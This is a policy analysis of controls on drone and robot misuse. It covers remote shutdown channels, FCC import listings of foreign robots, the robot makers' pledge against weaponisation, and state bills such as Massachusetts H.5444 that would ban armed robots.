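If an intruder takes over thousands of robots at once, nobody can press every stop button in time. Remote shutdown would let the maker stop them all. The nearest drone precedent is DJI's reported decision to restrict flights over Iraq and Syria.

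An intruder may gain control of the shutdown channel, as with any remote link to a robot. Even a correct shutdown order could cause harm if it stopped every robot in a hospital during an emergency. A government could also press a maker to switch off robots in a rival country.

The best way to reduce the danger is to limit what the channel can do. For autonomous mobile machines, the EU's machinery regulation lets a remote supervisor only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area it works in, directly or indirectly. An emergency channel could accept only a stop command, so that someone next to the robot would have to restart it. An intruder could then use the channel to cause disruption, but not to spy on anyone or direct the robot's arms.

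A channel for stopping robots remotely would be worth having for most people, because a robot that stops unexpectedly is usually less dangerous than one under a stranger's control. The two risks are closer in hospitals and care homes, where operators may reasonably want to approve any remote stop themselves.

Someone also has to decide who can order a shutdown, and Britain's proposed drone powers offer a useful model. The UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe two decisions. A very senior officer or official authorises the equipment for a particular site or type of property, for up to 12 months. Before anyone uses it, a second person must be satisfied that its use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, a designated deputy can give the first approval orally, but that approval lapses after 72 hours.

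For robots, this would mean agreeing in advance who can stop which machines and on what evidence. Owners could always stop their own robots. A maker could stop a whole fleet if it had evidence of a takeover, but would have to tell the owners promptly. The police could order a particular robot shut down only with the approval of a court or a senior officer. Any shutdown would have to leave the robot's log intact.

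## Import bans, purchase restrictions and the size of the installed base

Police can stop a drone or robot that somebody already owns, but governments and makers can act earlier by controlling sales, exports and imports. So far, these controls have done little to keep consumer drones away from people who misuse them, mainly because drones were on sale in too many places. The United States has now restricted imports of robots too, but for reasons that have little to do with misuse by owners.

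### Where Islamic State got its quadcopters

Between 2016 and 2019, investigators from Conflict Armament Research examined 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces had captured from Islamic State. They could trace only seven, to independent distributors in the Middle East, Central Asia and South-East Asia, according to UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research.

Two of the seven drones had gone to a Middle Eastern company in August 2016. The company told the investigators that it sold its drones one at a time for cash and kept no record of customers or serial numbers. The manufacturer had described the drones as "digital cameras" on the shipping papers, which made it harder for customs officers to notice them. The investigators found no evidence that either company knew where the drones would end up.

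Another distributor said it had sold a quadcopter to an IT company in Iraq, which denied buying it. The US Treasury had sanctioned the distributor in November 2015, accusing it of buying drones for Hezbollah. The distributor's chief executive denied the accusation, and the investigators found no link between it and Islamic State's purchases.

A law against selling drones to terrorists would not have stopped a shop that did not know who its customers were. If shops had been required to record serial numbers and buyers, investigators would at least have had a name, though possibly a false one. Only ten of the 21 states in the UN survey had such a requirement.

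Sellers of specialised parts have a better chance of noticing a suspicious order. In December 2014 a European company that mainly supplied tills to restaurants and shops bought a small jet engine for €2,400 and had it sent to the Middle East. The company belonged to a network that was buying for Islamic State, and the mismatch between its business and its order could have warned the supplier. In 2021, officials in the Philippines stopped an export of 117 boxes of motors, declared as parts for robots, because the motors were better than civilian uses required.

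Ending commercial sales of drones would leave other ways to get them. The states in the survey reported commercial purchase most often, followed by smuggling (11 states), illicit manufacture or modification (10) and supply by a foreign government (8). On average, each state reported between two and three routes. One government with long experience of drone attacks said it had not seen a factory-made drone used in one for two or three years. A group with its own workshop can build drones from wood and engines, which no government could sensibly restrict.

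### Suspending sales and licensing exports

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DJI suspended its business in both countries. The company said it did not want anyone to use its drones in combat. Soldiers on both sides kept flying DJI drones, which traders and volunteers bought in other countries and brought in.

China followed with export controls in September 2023. Exporters needed a licence for certain drones and parts, such as some engines and infrared cameras, and the government banned the export of any civilian drone for military use. A year later it dropped the temporary controls on some consumer models and extended the ban to exports for terrorism. Ukrainian buyers complained of higher prices and delays, but Ukraine and Russia still built enormous numbers of drones, using many Chinese parts.

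Import bans and purchase restrictions probably made it more expensive to supply an army, which needs thousands of drones a month. They matter much less to a group that needs five, because one traveller can carry that many in a suitcase. Nobody seems to have measured how these measures affect armed groups.

Import bans and purchase restrictions may work better for robots than for drones. Humanoids are harder to smuggle in luggage because they are bulky, and buyers are less likely to pay cash at a market stall for something that costs thousands of dollars. Makers also sell many of their robots directly, so they can keep a record of each sale. These advantages will shrink as robots get cheaper and a second-hand market grows.

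### How the American restrictions work

The United States has mostly restricted drones and robots through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. Companies need the FCC's authorisation before they can import, advertise or sell most electronic devices. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it can't authorise anything on the list. Adding a type of product to the list therefore prevents new models from being sold in the United States.

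The FCC's list began with named companies, such as the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE in 2021. Drones were added through a 2024 law that gave the government a year to review the leading Chinese drone makers. Their products would go on the list if the review went against them or wasn't finished. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added DJI's products, along with all other drones made outside the United States and their most important parts.

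On 28 July 2026 the FCC did the same for "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices". Its notice (FCC, 2026) quotes the agencies' view that foreign governments could use robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies also worried about depending on foreign suppliers.

According to the law firm Sidley's guide, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the new entry covers robots that move over the ground at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any dock, and have a sensor, a data connection and control software. The connection must carry at least 200 kilobits a second, which is far slower than ordinary home Wi-Fi. The entry excludes cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and industrial robots that stay in one place.

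That definition covers humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots and delivery robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that it also covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, though the FCC confirmed this only in supplementary guidance.

The ban treats a robot as "foreign-produced" unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all its parts. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If an American company assembles a robot in Ohio from $10,000 worth of parts, including $4,000 worth of Japanese motors, American parts make up at most 60% of the cost. The robot is therefore foreign-produced, even though the company is American and Japan is an ally.

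Only a robot's hardware determines whether it counts as foreign. The definition of its software includes the weights of its AI model (the numbers the model learns in training), but these don't affect the result. A German robot is on the list whichever model it runs, and a robot built in Ohio from American parts can run a Chinese language model and stay off the list.

### Exceptions and machines already approved

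A maker can ask for a conditional approval, which takes its robot off the list. Only the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) can grant one for robots. The maker has to disclose its owners and suppliers, say where the robot's design and software come from, and state how many Americans it will hire and how much factory space it will add. An officer of the company must certify the application, and the Department's decision is final. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

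| | Drones | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the list | 22 December 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
| Parts sold separately | Eight categories covered | Not covered |
| Products that pass the American-content test | Exempt until 1 January 2028 | Never covered |
| Other exemptions | Toy drones, and models the Pentagon has cleared (until 1 January 2028) | None for a whole class in July |
| Who can approve a foreign model | Department of War or Department of Homeland Security | Department of War |
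| Software updates for older models | Until at least January 2029 | Until at least January 2029 |

Neither entry requires anyone to give up a machine they already own. The FCC (2026) confirms in a fact sheet that shops can still import and sell robot models it has already authorised, and that people can keep the robots they own. The ban also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, although spying was one of the main reasons for it.

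Rules that took effect in December 2025 barred makers from changing equipment on the Covered List, even if the FCC had authorised it years earlier. Without waivers, the rules would have blocked security fixes. The FCC granted temporary waivers for drones after listing them, and in May 2026 it extended the waivers by two years, to January 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026). The FCC (2026) issued a waiver for robots on the day it listed them. This waiver covers software updates that keep a robot working or fix a flaw, but not hardware changes.

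If the waiver lapses, manufacturers will not be legally allowed to fix known security flaws in robots people already own, so a measure against hacking would make hacking easier. Making the permission to fix flaws permanent would be safer.

The FCC revised its guidance on robots on 20 August, according to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that in October the agency granted Intel an exemption for foreign-made factory robots. New rules that month also let the FCC ban devices for containing parts from particular companies.

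### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, now before the House, was initially the main proposal for restricting Chinese robots, but the FCC's action has partly overtaken it. The bill would order security agencies to review humanoids and robot dogs from China and other countries that the government classes as adversaries. Robots that failed the review would go on the Covered List. The House Select Committee on China's *GUARD Act Endorsements* gives hidden access for spying or sabotage as an example of what would make a robot fail.

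A House subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on 1 September 2026, with no recorded opposition, according to Legis1. The bill then needed approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee before it could reach the House floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Advances Broadband Bills* (2026). The Senate would also have to pass it.

The bill is narrower than the FCC's listing. It doesn't cover vacuum cleaners or robots from most countries, and it expressly protects robots that come from NATO members and other major allies. It could still matter because a later administration could reverse the agencies' finding and reopen the market, while only Congress can repeal a law.

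### AUVSI's "drone lesson"

Robbins gave the fullest case for acting early six days before the FCC listed robots. AUVSI, the trade association he runs, had watched Chinese companies take over the American drone market. He told Congress that the cost of restricting a technology depends on its installed base, meaning the number of machines already in use, and that the installed base only grows. The argument has four steps:

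1. Chinese makers sell good products cheaply, with help from state subsidies.
2. Buyers train their staff, write software and plan their work around those products.
3. A ban then hurts the buyers as well as the makers, so politicians hesitate.
4. Each year of hesitation adds more machines and makes the ban more expensive.

His drone figures support the second and third steps. DJI had roughly 90% of the world's consumer drone market. When serious restrictions arrived, it also had about 70% of the market for all civilian drones and close to 80% of American commercial sales. In a 2021 survey, more than 90% of the American public safety agencies that flew drones used DJI's. A ban that grounded those drones would have hit fire and police departments first.

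Robbins also says that DJI made 96% of the drones detected in American airspace through late 2025. That figure comes from Remote ID signals, so it leaves out drones that weren't broadcasting them. DJI builds Remote ID into its newer models, which probably raises its share of detections.

The robot market is much smaller than the drone market. Even the higher estimate of humanoid shipments in 2025, about 16,000 worldwide, is a small fraction of the number of drones registered in the United States alone. But the Chinese share of humanoid shipments rose from roughly 90% that year to 97% in the first half of 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count. Unitree also sold more than 30,000 robot dogs between 2022 and September 2025.

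Buyers can switch suppliers quickly. Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the robot dog Spot, told Congress that university laboratories switched from American to cheaper Chinese robot dogs in 12 to 18 months. Robbins fears that students will later buy the brands they trained on. He also says that American police forces have begun buying Chinese robot dogs, just as they once bought Chinese drones.

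Boston Dynamics is one of the AUVSI members that gain when Congress shuts out their cheapest competitors. Brendan Schulman, who criticised DJI for dropping its geofencing, now runs policy for Boston Dynamics, and the FCC published his praise for the robot listing along with that of others. These companies' commercial interest in a ban is a reason to check the figures suggesting that it would cost little.

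China supplied only about 4% of American imports of industrial robots in 2024, worth roughly $30 million. Most industrial robots are fixed arms, which the FCC's listing excludes. The listing does include robot vacuum cleaners, but these are already in millions of American homes, so it is too late to act before an installed base exists. Robbins was defending the GUARD Act, which is narrower than the listing and for which a low estimate makes more sense.

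An installed base can also shrink. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Americans buy 20,000 foreign robots a year and each lasts five years. The number in use levels off at 100,000. If sales then stop, it falls to zero within five years without anybody confiscating a robot. The drone lesson is strongest against bans that force people to replace what they own, which the FCC has avoided. But even under the FCC's milder kind of ban, buyers who depend on one supplier lose access to its future models and perhaps to spare parts.

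### The objections

DJI complained that the government had published none of the evidence behind the drone listing. The company had spent much of 2025 asking for the security review that the 2024 law required, and it dismissed worries about its data as protectionism. The review's result may have been based on secret intelligence, but outsiders can't tell.

The chief objection to the robot listing is that it depends on where the maker builds a robot, not on how secure the robot is. A German company would need the Pentagon's permission to sell a new model even if it let independent testers examine every line of its software, while an American company whose robot passed the parts test would need no security review for the Covered List.

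Robbins argues that no audit can remove a Chinese company's legal duty to help China's intelligence services. This is a good reason to treat a Chinese robot in a defence factory differently from a Danish one, but not a reason to ban the Danish one. Robbins himself asked Congress to write protections for allies into the law, complaining that the drone restrictions had also covered allied producers that posed no comparable risk. The robot listing, issued a few days later, had the same problem.

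Supporters of the listing openly acknowledge that it also protects domestic industry. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls it mainly a security measure but welcomes "a protected commercial market" for American makers. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the ban applies to every country on paper but is widely understood to be aimed at China. The questions about hiring and factory space in the approval process also make more sense as industrial policy than as a test for spyware.

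For researchers and other users, the objection is cost. University laboratories moved to Chinese robot dogs because they were cheaper, and many have probably written software for them. They can keep the models they have and buy more of the same, but the next generation will cost them more or arrive later. Schools and small businesses face the same problem. American makers may eventually produce cheap robots, but according to Robbins, American drone makers are only now expanding after a decade of Chinese dominance.

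In early August, Chinese robot makers were still working out how the FCC's restrictions would affect their sales, according to *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026). They worried mainly about future products, since their authorised models remain on sale.

### What a ban does about misuse

The FCC designed its listing to guard against foreign governments and hackers, and the listing would probably not have stopped any of the known drone attacks by armed groups or extremists.

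| Case | What an American ban on new foreign models would have changed |
|---|---|
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | Nothing, because the traced drones came from distributors in Asia and the Middle East |
| Alleged plot against a Michigan military base, 2025 | Very little, because older DJI models would still have been on sale |
| Flights near World Cup stadiums, 2026 | Very little, as the ban had been in force for six months |
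| Alleged groping in Cologne, 2026 | Nothing, because Germany does not apply the ban |

The World Cup is the closest thing to a real test of the ban, which clearly didn't keep drones away. But nobody expected a ban on new models to remove the drones people already owned within six months. An older ban would have had more effect on which drones people flew, but probably not on what they did with them, because an American camera drone can also be used to scout a military base.

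A ban may reduce misuse somewhat by raising prices. The American company 1X charges about four times as much for its NEO as Unitree does for its R1. If the cheapest robots eventually disappeared from American shops, fewer people would own a humanoid, and a teenager looking for a livestreaming prop would probably choose something else. But higher prices would also keep robots out of schools and laboratories, which is a lot to give up to prevent pranks. A ban would do nothing about a partner who spies through a robot vacuum cleaner that the household already owns.

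The listing's stated grounds do include takeover. According to K&L Gates, the security agencies cited an incident in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. A thief or stalker could not misuse that many robots in person. According to Sidley, the flaw behind the incident exposed camera feeds and maps of people's homes.

Keeping out new foreign models will reduce this danger only if the American robots that replace them are more secure, which the ban doesn't require. An American maker can leave a default password on every robot and still satisfy the parts test. A security standard for all robots would address such flaws directly. But a standard can't stop a government from ordering its own companies to give it access to their robots, and a ban on Chinese robots adds protection against that.

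The ban's larger gap is that it doesn't cover existing models. Shops can sell any robot that Unitree or another maker had got authorised by 28 July 2026, for as long as the maker produces it. A future incident is therefore likely to involve one of these robots, and software updates will help their owners more than the listing will.

### Acting early on safety features

The size of the installed base is a better argument for requiring safety features early than for banning imports. Remote ID became compulsory when hundreds of thousands of drones were already in use, so older ones needed add-on modules, which slowed compliance. If drones had broadcast Remote ID signals since 2013, their owners would not have needed the modules.

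Governments could still require such features before most people buy a robot. A stop button that a visitor can reach, or a log that survives when someone switches the robot off, costs much less to design into a new model than to add to one already in somebody's home. Some of these features may be badly designed, because nobody has much experience with household robots yet. A rule that covers only new models and is reviewed every few years would limit the harm from such mistakes.

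Connected robots already need FCC authorisation before they can be sold in the United States, and foreign makers that want a conditional approval must also satisfy the Department of War. Those makers have to explain who owns them and where they will build factories. Congress could also require makers to show that a bystander can stop the robot and that they will fix security flaws for a stated number of years. The requirement would have to apply to American robots too, since an owner can misuse those just as easily. The FCC could not impose this requirement through the Covered List alone, because it may change the list only when the security agencies tell it to.

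## Laws and pledges against arming general-purpose robots

Unlike an import ban, which applies however a robot is used, a ban on arming robots affects only people who add a weapon to a robot or sell an armed one. The United States has had such a ban for drones since 2018. No state seems to have passed an equivalent for ground robots, although Massachusetts came close in 2026. For now, the main restraint on arming ground robots is a promise that six companies made in 2022.

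### The American ban on armed drones

In 2015 a Connecticut teenager posted a video of a drone firing a handgun, and the local police could not find a law that he had broken. Congress addressed such cases in section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which prohibits operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without the FAA's authorisation. The definition of a dangerous weapon comes from the law on weapons in federal buildings and covers anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury, apart from small pocket knives.

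The penalty is a civil fine of up to $25,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, which is a third of the maximum fine for drone violations in general. Because breaking the ban is not a crime in itself, the police can't use the ban to arrest someone who has an armed drone in the garage. The ban also covers only operating an armed drone, so it doesn't stop a company from making or selling one.

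In 2019 the FAA warned the public not to attach guns, fireworks or flamethrowers to drones, but it does not seem to have publicised any fine under section 363. Perhaps few people arm drones, or perhaps prosecutors bring heavier charges against those who do. The man arrested in 2024 over a plan to attack an electricity substation in Nashville, for example, was charged with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, which can bring a life sentence.

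Some states have gone further. Wisconsin, for example, made operating a weaponised drone a felony in 2014. But none of these drone laws covers a robot dog, which is not an aircraft.

### What six robot companies promised

In 2022 several people posted videos of commercial robots that they had fitted with weapons. According to Contreras (2022), in *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*, those videos led six companies to publish an open letter that October. Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree signed it, along with the Swiss robot dog maker ANYbotics, the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics, which develops robot software. The full letter, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, contains four commitments:

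- The companies will not arm their advanced mobile robots or the software that runs them.
- They will not support anyone else in doing so.
- "When possible", they will review what customers intend to do with the robots.
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The companies' promises not to arm robots or help others arm them are firm. Their promise to review customers has an escape clause, and they promised only to explore technical features. They set no deadline, appointed nobody to check compliance and named no consequence for a company that breaks its promises. They also wrote that they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. It is unclear whether an army's new armed robot dog would count as an existing technology.

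The companies had a commercial reason to sign as well as an ethical one. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said that for society to accept the technology, "the public needs to know they can trust it" (Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022)). That motive makes the promise more credible, since a company that sells robots to factories and hospitals stands to lose business if people associate its robots with guns. The companies also admitted that their commitment was not enough and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

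How much a company can achieve by reviewing its customers' plans depends on how it sells its robots. Boston Dynamics talks to prospective customers about their plans, which is practical because most of its customers are businesses. Its terms of sale forbid using its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate people or animals. According to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, the company would revoke the licence of a customer who armed one. Unitree sells humanoids online to anyone for $4,900, so interviewing every buyer would be impractical.

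Progress on technical features has been slow. Playter told senators in December 2023 that Boston Dynamics had experimented with ways for a robot to detect that it had been armed, and had found this "a complex, substantial undertaking" (Playter (2023), in *Written Statement of Robert Playter*). He suggested a government-funded prize for solving the problem. Detection is hard partly because customers routinely attach cameras, sensors and robotic arms to these robots, so extra equipment is not suspicious. Today's models are much better at recognising objects than those of 2023, but no signatory seems to have announced a working detector.

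### Armed robots after the pledge

Armies still went ahead with arming robots. Playter told the senators that he had noticed "with some surprise" a video of US Marines testing a Chinese-made robot dog armed with a rocket launcher. He raised this experiment, described earlier, as a warning about the security of foreign robots. It also showed that a customer can arm a robot without its maker's help.

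China's armed forces have shown interest in armed robots. *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026) cites reports of robot dogs carrying machine guns in a joint exercise in Cambodia, and of armed "robot wolves" in a Chinese military parade in September 2025. Fiorillo, the chief lawyer of Boston Dynamics, does not say which companies made these robots, so the reports do not show that Unitree broke its promise.

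In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, after earlier reports had linked the company to the Chinese military. By law, a company qualifies for the list if it is controlled by, works for or contributes to China's military or defence industry, even if it has never put a weapon on a robot. The listing is therefore evidence of Unitree's ties to the military, but only indirect evidence about whether it has kept the pledge. The listing mainly affects Pentagon contracts, and the public can still buy Unitree's robots.

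The flamethrower robot is more damaging to the pledge. The American company Throwflame sells it, and Fiorillo says that the robot is "obviously" a rebranded Unitree product. If so, Throwflame has been openly selling an armed version of a signatory's robot to the public. Unitree may not have known at first, but the advertising has been public since 2024. Either its customer review missed a buyer that was easy to find, or the company knew and let the sales continue, which would be hard to reconcile with its promise not to support others in arming robots.

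All of this comes from a competitor that wants Congress to restrict Chinese robots. Unitree does not seem to have responded publicly to Fiorillo's account, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it tried to stop the sales.

Many companies never signed the letter. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, had built one that carries a rifle and marketed it to the military, according to the ACLU of Florida. AgiBot, which shipped the most humanoids in the first half of 2026, was founded the year after the letter. Fiorillo counts dozens of Chinese humanoid companies. As new companies start selling robots, the pledge by six companies covers a smaller share of the market.

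A company can also change its mind, as DJI did about geofencing. Skydio, a leading supplier of drones to American police forces, had led people to believe that it would stop the military from arming its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had got this wrong and that such bans were "ultimately misguided". Bry was talking about soldiers, who have a stronger claim to armed drones than hobbyists do. But police forces also buy from Skydio, and its policy was the only thing that might have kept weapons off their drones.

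### The Massachusetts bill

Boston Dynamics says it helped develop a Massachusetts bill that would turn the pledge into law. The current version is the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), or H.5444. It defines a robotic device as one that can move or fly at a distance from its operator, by command or in response to sensors, so it covers drones as well as humanoids and robot dogs. Its definition of weapons includes guns, explosives, irritant sprays, projectiles and lasers meant to injure.

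| Offence | First conviction | Later convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating an armed robot | 18 months to 5 years in prison | 5 to 7 years for the second, rising to 10 to 15 years for the fourth |
| Knowingly using any robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass somebody or physically restrain them | Up to 2½ years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $15,000, or both |

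Anyone convicted of the armed-robot offence would have to serve at least 18 months. People harmed by a violation could also sue for damages or a court order, and recover their legal fees if they won.

The bill exempts the US military, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working on Pentagon contracts. The state attorney general could grant waivers for education, for testing technology that detects or prevents arming, and for entertainment, so a film company could apply to use a robot with a working weapon on set.

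Under the bill, the police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for some training. The training clause seems to contain a drafting error, because it refers to the property exemption and to itself but omits bomb disposal, which presumably needs the most practice. The police would have to file quarterly reports of every use of an armed robot, and the state would publish the reports once a year.

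One summary of the bill makes it sound looser on the police than it is, and another makes it sound stricter. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes an exemption for emergencies involving imminent threats. In the bill, that exemption covers only the destruction of property, so it would let officers use an armed robot to break down a door but not to injure the person behind it. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that police would need a warrant to use a drone on private property or for surveillance. The version the House passed applies that requirement only to robots fitted with a weapon or a device for disabling bombs, so it would not change the rules for an ordinary camera drone.

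Supporters of the Massachusetts bill include the ACLU of Massachusetts, the robotics organisation MassRobotics and AUVSI, the trade association that Robbins runs. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) quotes a Boston Dynamics lawyer who told legislators that people were mounting machine guns on robot dogs and selling flamethrower robots. Civil liberties groups and industries rarely want the same restriction, but the industry gives up very little here because the companies that testified were not selling armed robots to civilians.

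The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and the next day it went to the Senate's budget committee. It was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). Formal sessions normally end on 31 July of the second year of the two-year legislative session. New rules allow later ones for bills that the two chambers are already negotiating over (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026), but the Senate had not voted on this one. The bill can still pass in an informal session, but a single objection there can stop it.

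There is no sign that the bill had become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new legislature meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again, as they did when the previous version lapsed at the end of 2024. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017.

### Bills in other states

Both chambers of California's legislature approved a ban on armed robots with no votes against it, according to Mintz, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have made a violation an infraction, the mildest kind of offence in California, and it deliberately made no exception for the police, Police Magazine (2024) reports. The bill's sponsor, Akilah Weber, said late opposition had "blindsided" her and that she planned to try again (DroneXL's *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones*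 (2024)).

Elsewhere the bills differ mainly in whom they would restrict. One New York proposal would restrict civilians, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Another New York bill applies only to the police, and would bar them from using robots that are armed or might injure someone, and from using robots for surveillance (Legilist's *S 3049* (2025)).

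| Bill | Whom it would restrict | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Everyone, with exceptions for the military and some police work | Passed the House in May 2026, then in a Senate committee |
| California AB 2681 | Everyone, including the police | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York civilian ban | Civilians | Proposed in 2025 |
| New York S 3049 | The police | In a Senate committee in January 2026 |
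| Montana proposal | Everyone, including local police | Proposed in 2025 |

### Whether to exempt the police

Robot makers defend police use of robots, mostly unarmed ones. Playter told senators that Spot keeps officers at a distance from armed suspects, inspects suspicious packages and carries food, water or a communications link during negotiations. In Florida, officers used the robot to see into a car where a three-year-old hostage was trapped, and rescued the child unharmed. Boston Dynamics wants any ban to exempt bomb squads, which use robots to disable explosives, but its own terms forbid arming its robots.

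Newsom wanted to give police more latitude than the bill did. He wrote in his veto statement that police sometimes use remotely operated robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against armed and barricaded suspects, to drive them out or to protect officers. An officer who is not in the line of fire may also have less reason to shoot.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, takes the opposite view. In June 2026 it demanded that laws cover both drones and robots, forbid the police to use either to hurt anyone, and stop governments from buying armed ones. EFF would include pepper spray, rubber bullets and tasers in the ban, because in a chaotic situation they can easily hit bystanders. It is particularly worried about a company that planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools this autumn. The drones are designed to crash into an attacker or spray irritants.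 EFF points out that demonstrations of the drones used stationary dummies, so they give little evidence of how the drones would perform against a person with a gun in a corridor full of children.

EFF returned to the issue on 30 November, when Guariglia (2026) argued in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that UN talks deal with autonomous weapons in war, but no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots at home. Some cities do have their own rules. San Francisco's governing board voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in some situations, then reversed itself after an outcry. EFF considers the resulting policy too weak because it covers only deadly force by robots.

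The police have rarely used this power. In 2016 the Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot, the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). The ACLU of Florida, writing after the San Francisco vote, knew of no other case. The exemption Newsom wanted would also have protected less-lethal force, which police use more often, but he gave no figures.

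The police exemption can make misuse more likely, even though lawful police use is not itself misuse in the sense used here. If police forces buy armed robots, companies have a reason to design and sell them, and an outsider could take over any of them. Fiorillo names four American police departments and one emergency services agency that have recently adopted Chinese robot dogs, the type in which researchers have found security flaws. A hacker could use an unarmed robot to spy or make trouble, but a hacked armed robot would be far more dangerous.

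The Massachusetts bill handles this reasonably well. It lets police use robots for the jobs where robots have the clearest record, and leaves force against people to officers. It would also forbid a killing by robot like the one in Dallas, where the suspect had already shot several officers dead, and some people will think that too strict. A legislature that agrees with them could allow such a use in a narrow emergency, with a senior officer's approval and a public report, without opening the way to routine armed patrols.

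### Whether a ban stops only the law-abiding

The drone record mostly supports the obvious objection to all these bills, that a law about robots won't deter someone planning a murder. Islamic State ignored every rule, and the plotters van 't Land studied were already risking long sentences.

Defenders of the Massachusetts bill reply that a ban lets the police act before anyone gets hurt. Michael Day, who introduced it on the House floor, said that Massachusetts would not "wait for tragedy to occur". He cited the Nashville plot and the case of an Arizona teenager, sentenced in May 2026 for planning to set off an explosive attached to a drone at a Phoenix pride parade. These are weak examples, because in both cases the authorities acted in time under existing laws. A new law is least necessary for plots involving explosives.

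The reply is stronger when the weapon is legal. In much of the United States an adult can lawfully own both a gun and a robot dog, and without a specific law it may be legal to combine them until somebody is threatened or hurt. The Massachusetts bill would make possession a crime, so the police could seize the machine and charge its owner before then. Section 363 wouldn't allow this, because it only provides for a fine for a flight. In countries that let few people own guns, such as Britain, the police can already act earlier, so a robot ban would add less.

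A ban would probably affect sellers most. A company that sells flamethrower robots needs a website, a payment system and a delivery address, so the authorities can find it easily, and the threat of prison or a lawsuit would probably end its sales in the state. The company would also know that it was selling armed robots, whereas the distributors whose ordinary drones ended up with Islamic State could plausibly say they had not known where the drones would end up.

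People who arm robots for online videos are also easy to catch, since they publish the evidence themselves. They may have more influence than such a small group would be expected to have, because drone attacks spread largely by imitation and a popular video of an armed robot shows others that it can be done. Stopping them would not keep a terrorist from having the idea, but it would remove some of the demonstrations.

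The objection holds for committed attackers, but not for most of the people who have armed commercial robots so far. They did it openly because it was legal or because they thought nobody would stop them.

### How well the ban would carry over to robots

Of all the controls on drones, a ban on attaching weapons is the easiest to apply to robots, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to arm one. Other controls get in the way of more legitimate users. DJI's no-fly zones blocked drone flights by airlines and fire crews, and a model that refuses harmful orders will also refuse some harmless ones. A law against arming robots would inconvenience some film-makers, researchers and bomb squads, but the Massachusetts bill provides for all three. Ordinary police and courts can enforce such a law without a register, a new agency or a software update.

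Enforcement should also be easier than with drones, since police can catch a walking robot more easily. The Covered List does not help here because it applies regardless of what someone has mounted on a robot.

The ban would cover only a small part of robot misuse. It does not address spying, and the Massachusetts offence of harassment by robot is also limited. Criminal harassment in that state requires a pattern of acts that seriously alarm a particular person, so the offence probably would not cover a partner who secretly watches the victim through a household robot. It also would not clearly cover a single incident like the alleged groping in Cologne, though the ordinary law on indecent assault probably would.

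The fixed minimum sentence is a weakness because it applies equally to a machine gun and an irritant spray, and to a gang member and a student who wanted a funny video. A ban is most likely to catch students like this, and judges and juries sometimes avoid convicting people when they think the punishment is too harsh. A fine and confiscation for a first minor offence would be easier to apply consistently.

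State laws also leave sellers free to move to a neighboring state. Fiorillo has asked Congress for a national framework for robotics that includes "clear prohibitions on misuse" and overrides state rules in areas such as safety standards and commercial deployment. A national ban on making, selling and possessing armed robots would be better than fifty different state bans. But if Congress overrode state laws and copied section 363, which restricts only operators and punishes them only with a fine, the flamethrower robot could stay on sale in every state.
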